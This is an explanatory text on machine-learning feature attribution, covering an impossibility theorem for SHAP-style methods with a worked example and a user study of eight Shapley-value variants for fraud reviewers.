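SHAP and Integrated Gradients are *complete* (their attributions add up to the total, as Shapley values do) and *linear* (the attributions for a sum of functions are the sums of the attributions for each function). Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that such methods can do no better than guessing on some questions about a model's behaviour near an input.

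The theorem makes two further assumptions. The class of possible models must be rich enough that behaviour near the input does not restrict behaviour elsewhere, which is true of neural networks. The question must also concern a neighbourhood that excludes at least part of the background data, as when asking whether a slight increase in one feature would raise the output. Under the theorem's assumptions, for any rule that turns the attribution into a yes or a no, the guaranteed rate of correct answers when the truth is yes plus the guaranteed rate when the truth is no cannot exceed 1, the total that a coin flip achieves.

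A variation on the two-feature example shows the reason. Let the log-odds be g(x₁) − 1.5·x₂, and use (0, 0) as the only background case. In one model, g(x₁) is 2.5·x₁. In another, g rises from 0 at x₁ = 0 to 2.75 at x₁ = 0.9, then falls to 2.5 at x₁ = 1 and 2.25 at x₁ = 1.1. Both models have SHAP values of (2.5, −1.5) at (1, 1), because only the values of g at 0 and 1 matter. But raising x₁ slightly from 1 increases the log-odds in the first model and lowers them in the second. A user who sees only the attributions must predict the same direction of change for both models and will be wrong about one.

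The attribution of 2.5 still correctly measures how much the output changes between the background case and the input, but the theorem shows that it can be useless for answering a different question. The theorem also concerns the worst case over a rich class of models, and attributions may be informative for a narrower class. If we know that the classifier is linear, we can infer from an attribution of 2.5 for a feature one unit above its mean that the slope is 2.5.

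Someone with access to the model can also test it directly. Raising x₁ to 1.1 and running both models again would distinguish them. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task first and then evaluating the model repeatedly for that task, which can work better than a complex attribution method. The plain gradient is not complete, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. The gradient gives the right answer for sufficiently small changes.

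### Eight Shapley variants in front of analysts

Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, tested whether the choice of Shapley values matters to people who review a model's decisions. Thirty-seven participants, five of them professional fraud analysts, completed 3,735 reviews. The cases came from five datasets on maternal health, credit, income and card fraud. Participants saw a risk score from a logistic regression or boosted trees, a bar chart of the four largest attributions and short written reasons. They judged whether the case was risky and rated their confidence and the clarity of the explanation. Some reviews omitted the explanation for comparison.

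The table gives odds ratios, adjusted for case difficulty and differences between participants. A ratio of 1.5 means the odds were 1.5 times as high. Accuracy and confidence are compared with giving no explanation, and clarity with the average explanation. The last column shows how often the estimated top feature matched the one from a more careful calculation of the same Shapley values.

| What replaces a missing feature | Accuracy | Confidence | Clarity | Top feature matches |
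|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1.04 | 1.20 | 0.57 | 90% |
| The mean | 1.05 | 1.49 | 1.17 | 83% |
| Uniform random values | 0.84 | 1.02 | 0.79 | 86% |
| Draws from the joint distribution of the missing features | 0.76 | 1.11 | 1.18 | 80% |
| Draws from their separate distributions | 1.19 | 1.20 | 1.52 | 82% |
| Draws given the known features | 0.99 | 1.58 | 1.23 | 63% |
| Values from an altered input with a different prediction | 1.02 | 1.55 | 1.25 | 53% |
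| Draws from cases with selected outputs | 0.79 | 1.30 | 0.68 | 90% |

No variant significantly changed people's accuracy, though the study was too small to rule out moderate effects. The 95% interval is roughly 0.5 to 1.1 for draws from the joint distribution and 0.8 to 1.7 for draws from separate distributions. Their confidence rose most clearly with conditional removal, altered inputs and the mean. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues see a risk of automation bias because people became more certain without becoming more accurate.

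Scores on the usual tests did not match what participants found helpful. Replacing features with zero gave the best deletion score, and drawing replacement values from cases with selected outputs gave the best insertion score, but participants rated these two variants as the least clear. In an analysis of individual cases, none of the metrics was positively associated with clarity or confidence. Explanations that concentrated on fewer features were associated with lower confidence, contrary to the common assumption that shorter explanations are easier to use.

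Clarity and confidence are only part of what makes an explanation useful, and a faithful explanation of a confusing model may itself be confusing. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues therefore recommend using deletion scores and similar metrics for debugging, and running separate user studies to find out whether an explanation helps.

The study also does not separate differences between targets from errors in estimating them. It used neural networks to predict the Shapley values so that explanations would be fast enough for fraud review. The predicted top feature was wrong in 37% of cases with conditional removal and 47% with altered inputs. Confidence rose most with these two variants, even though they most often named the wrong top feature by their own definitions. Better estimates might have had a different effect.
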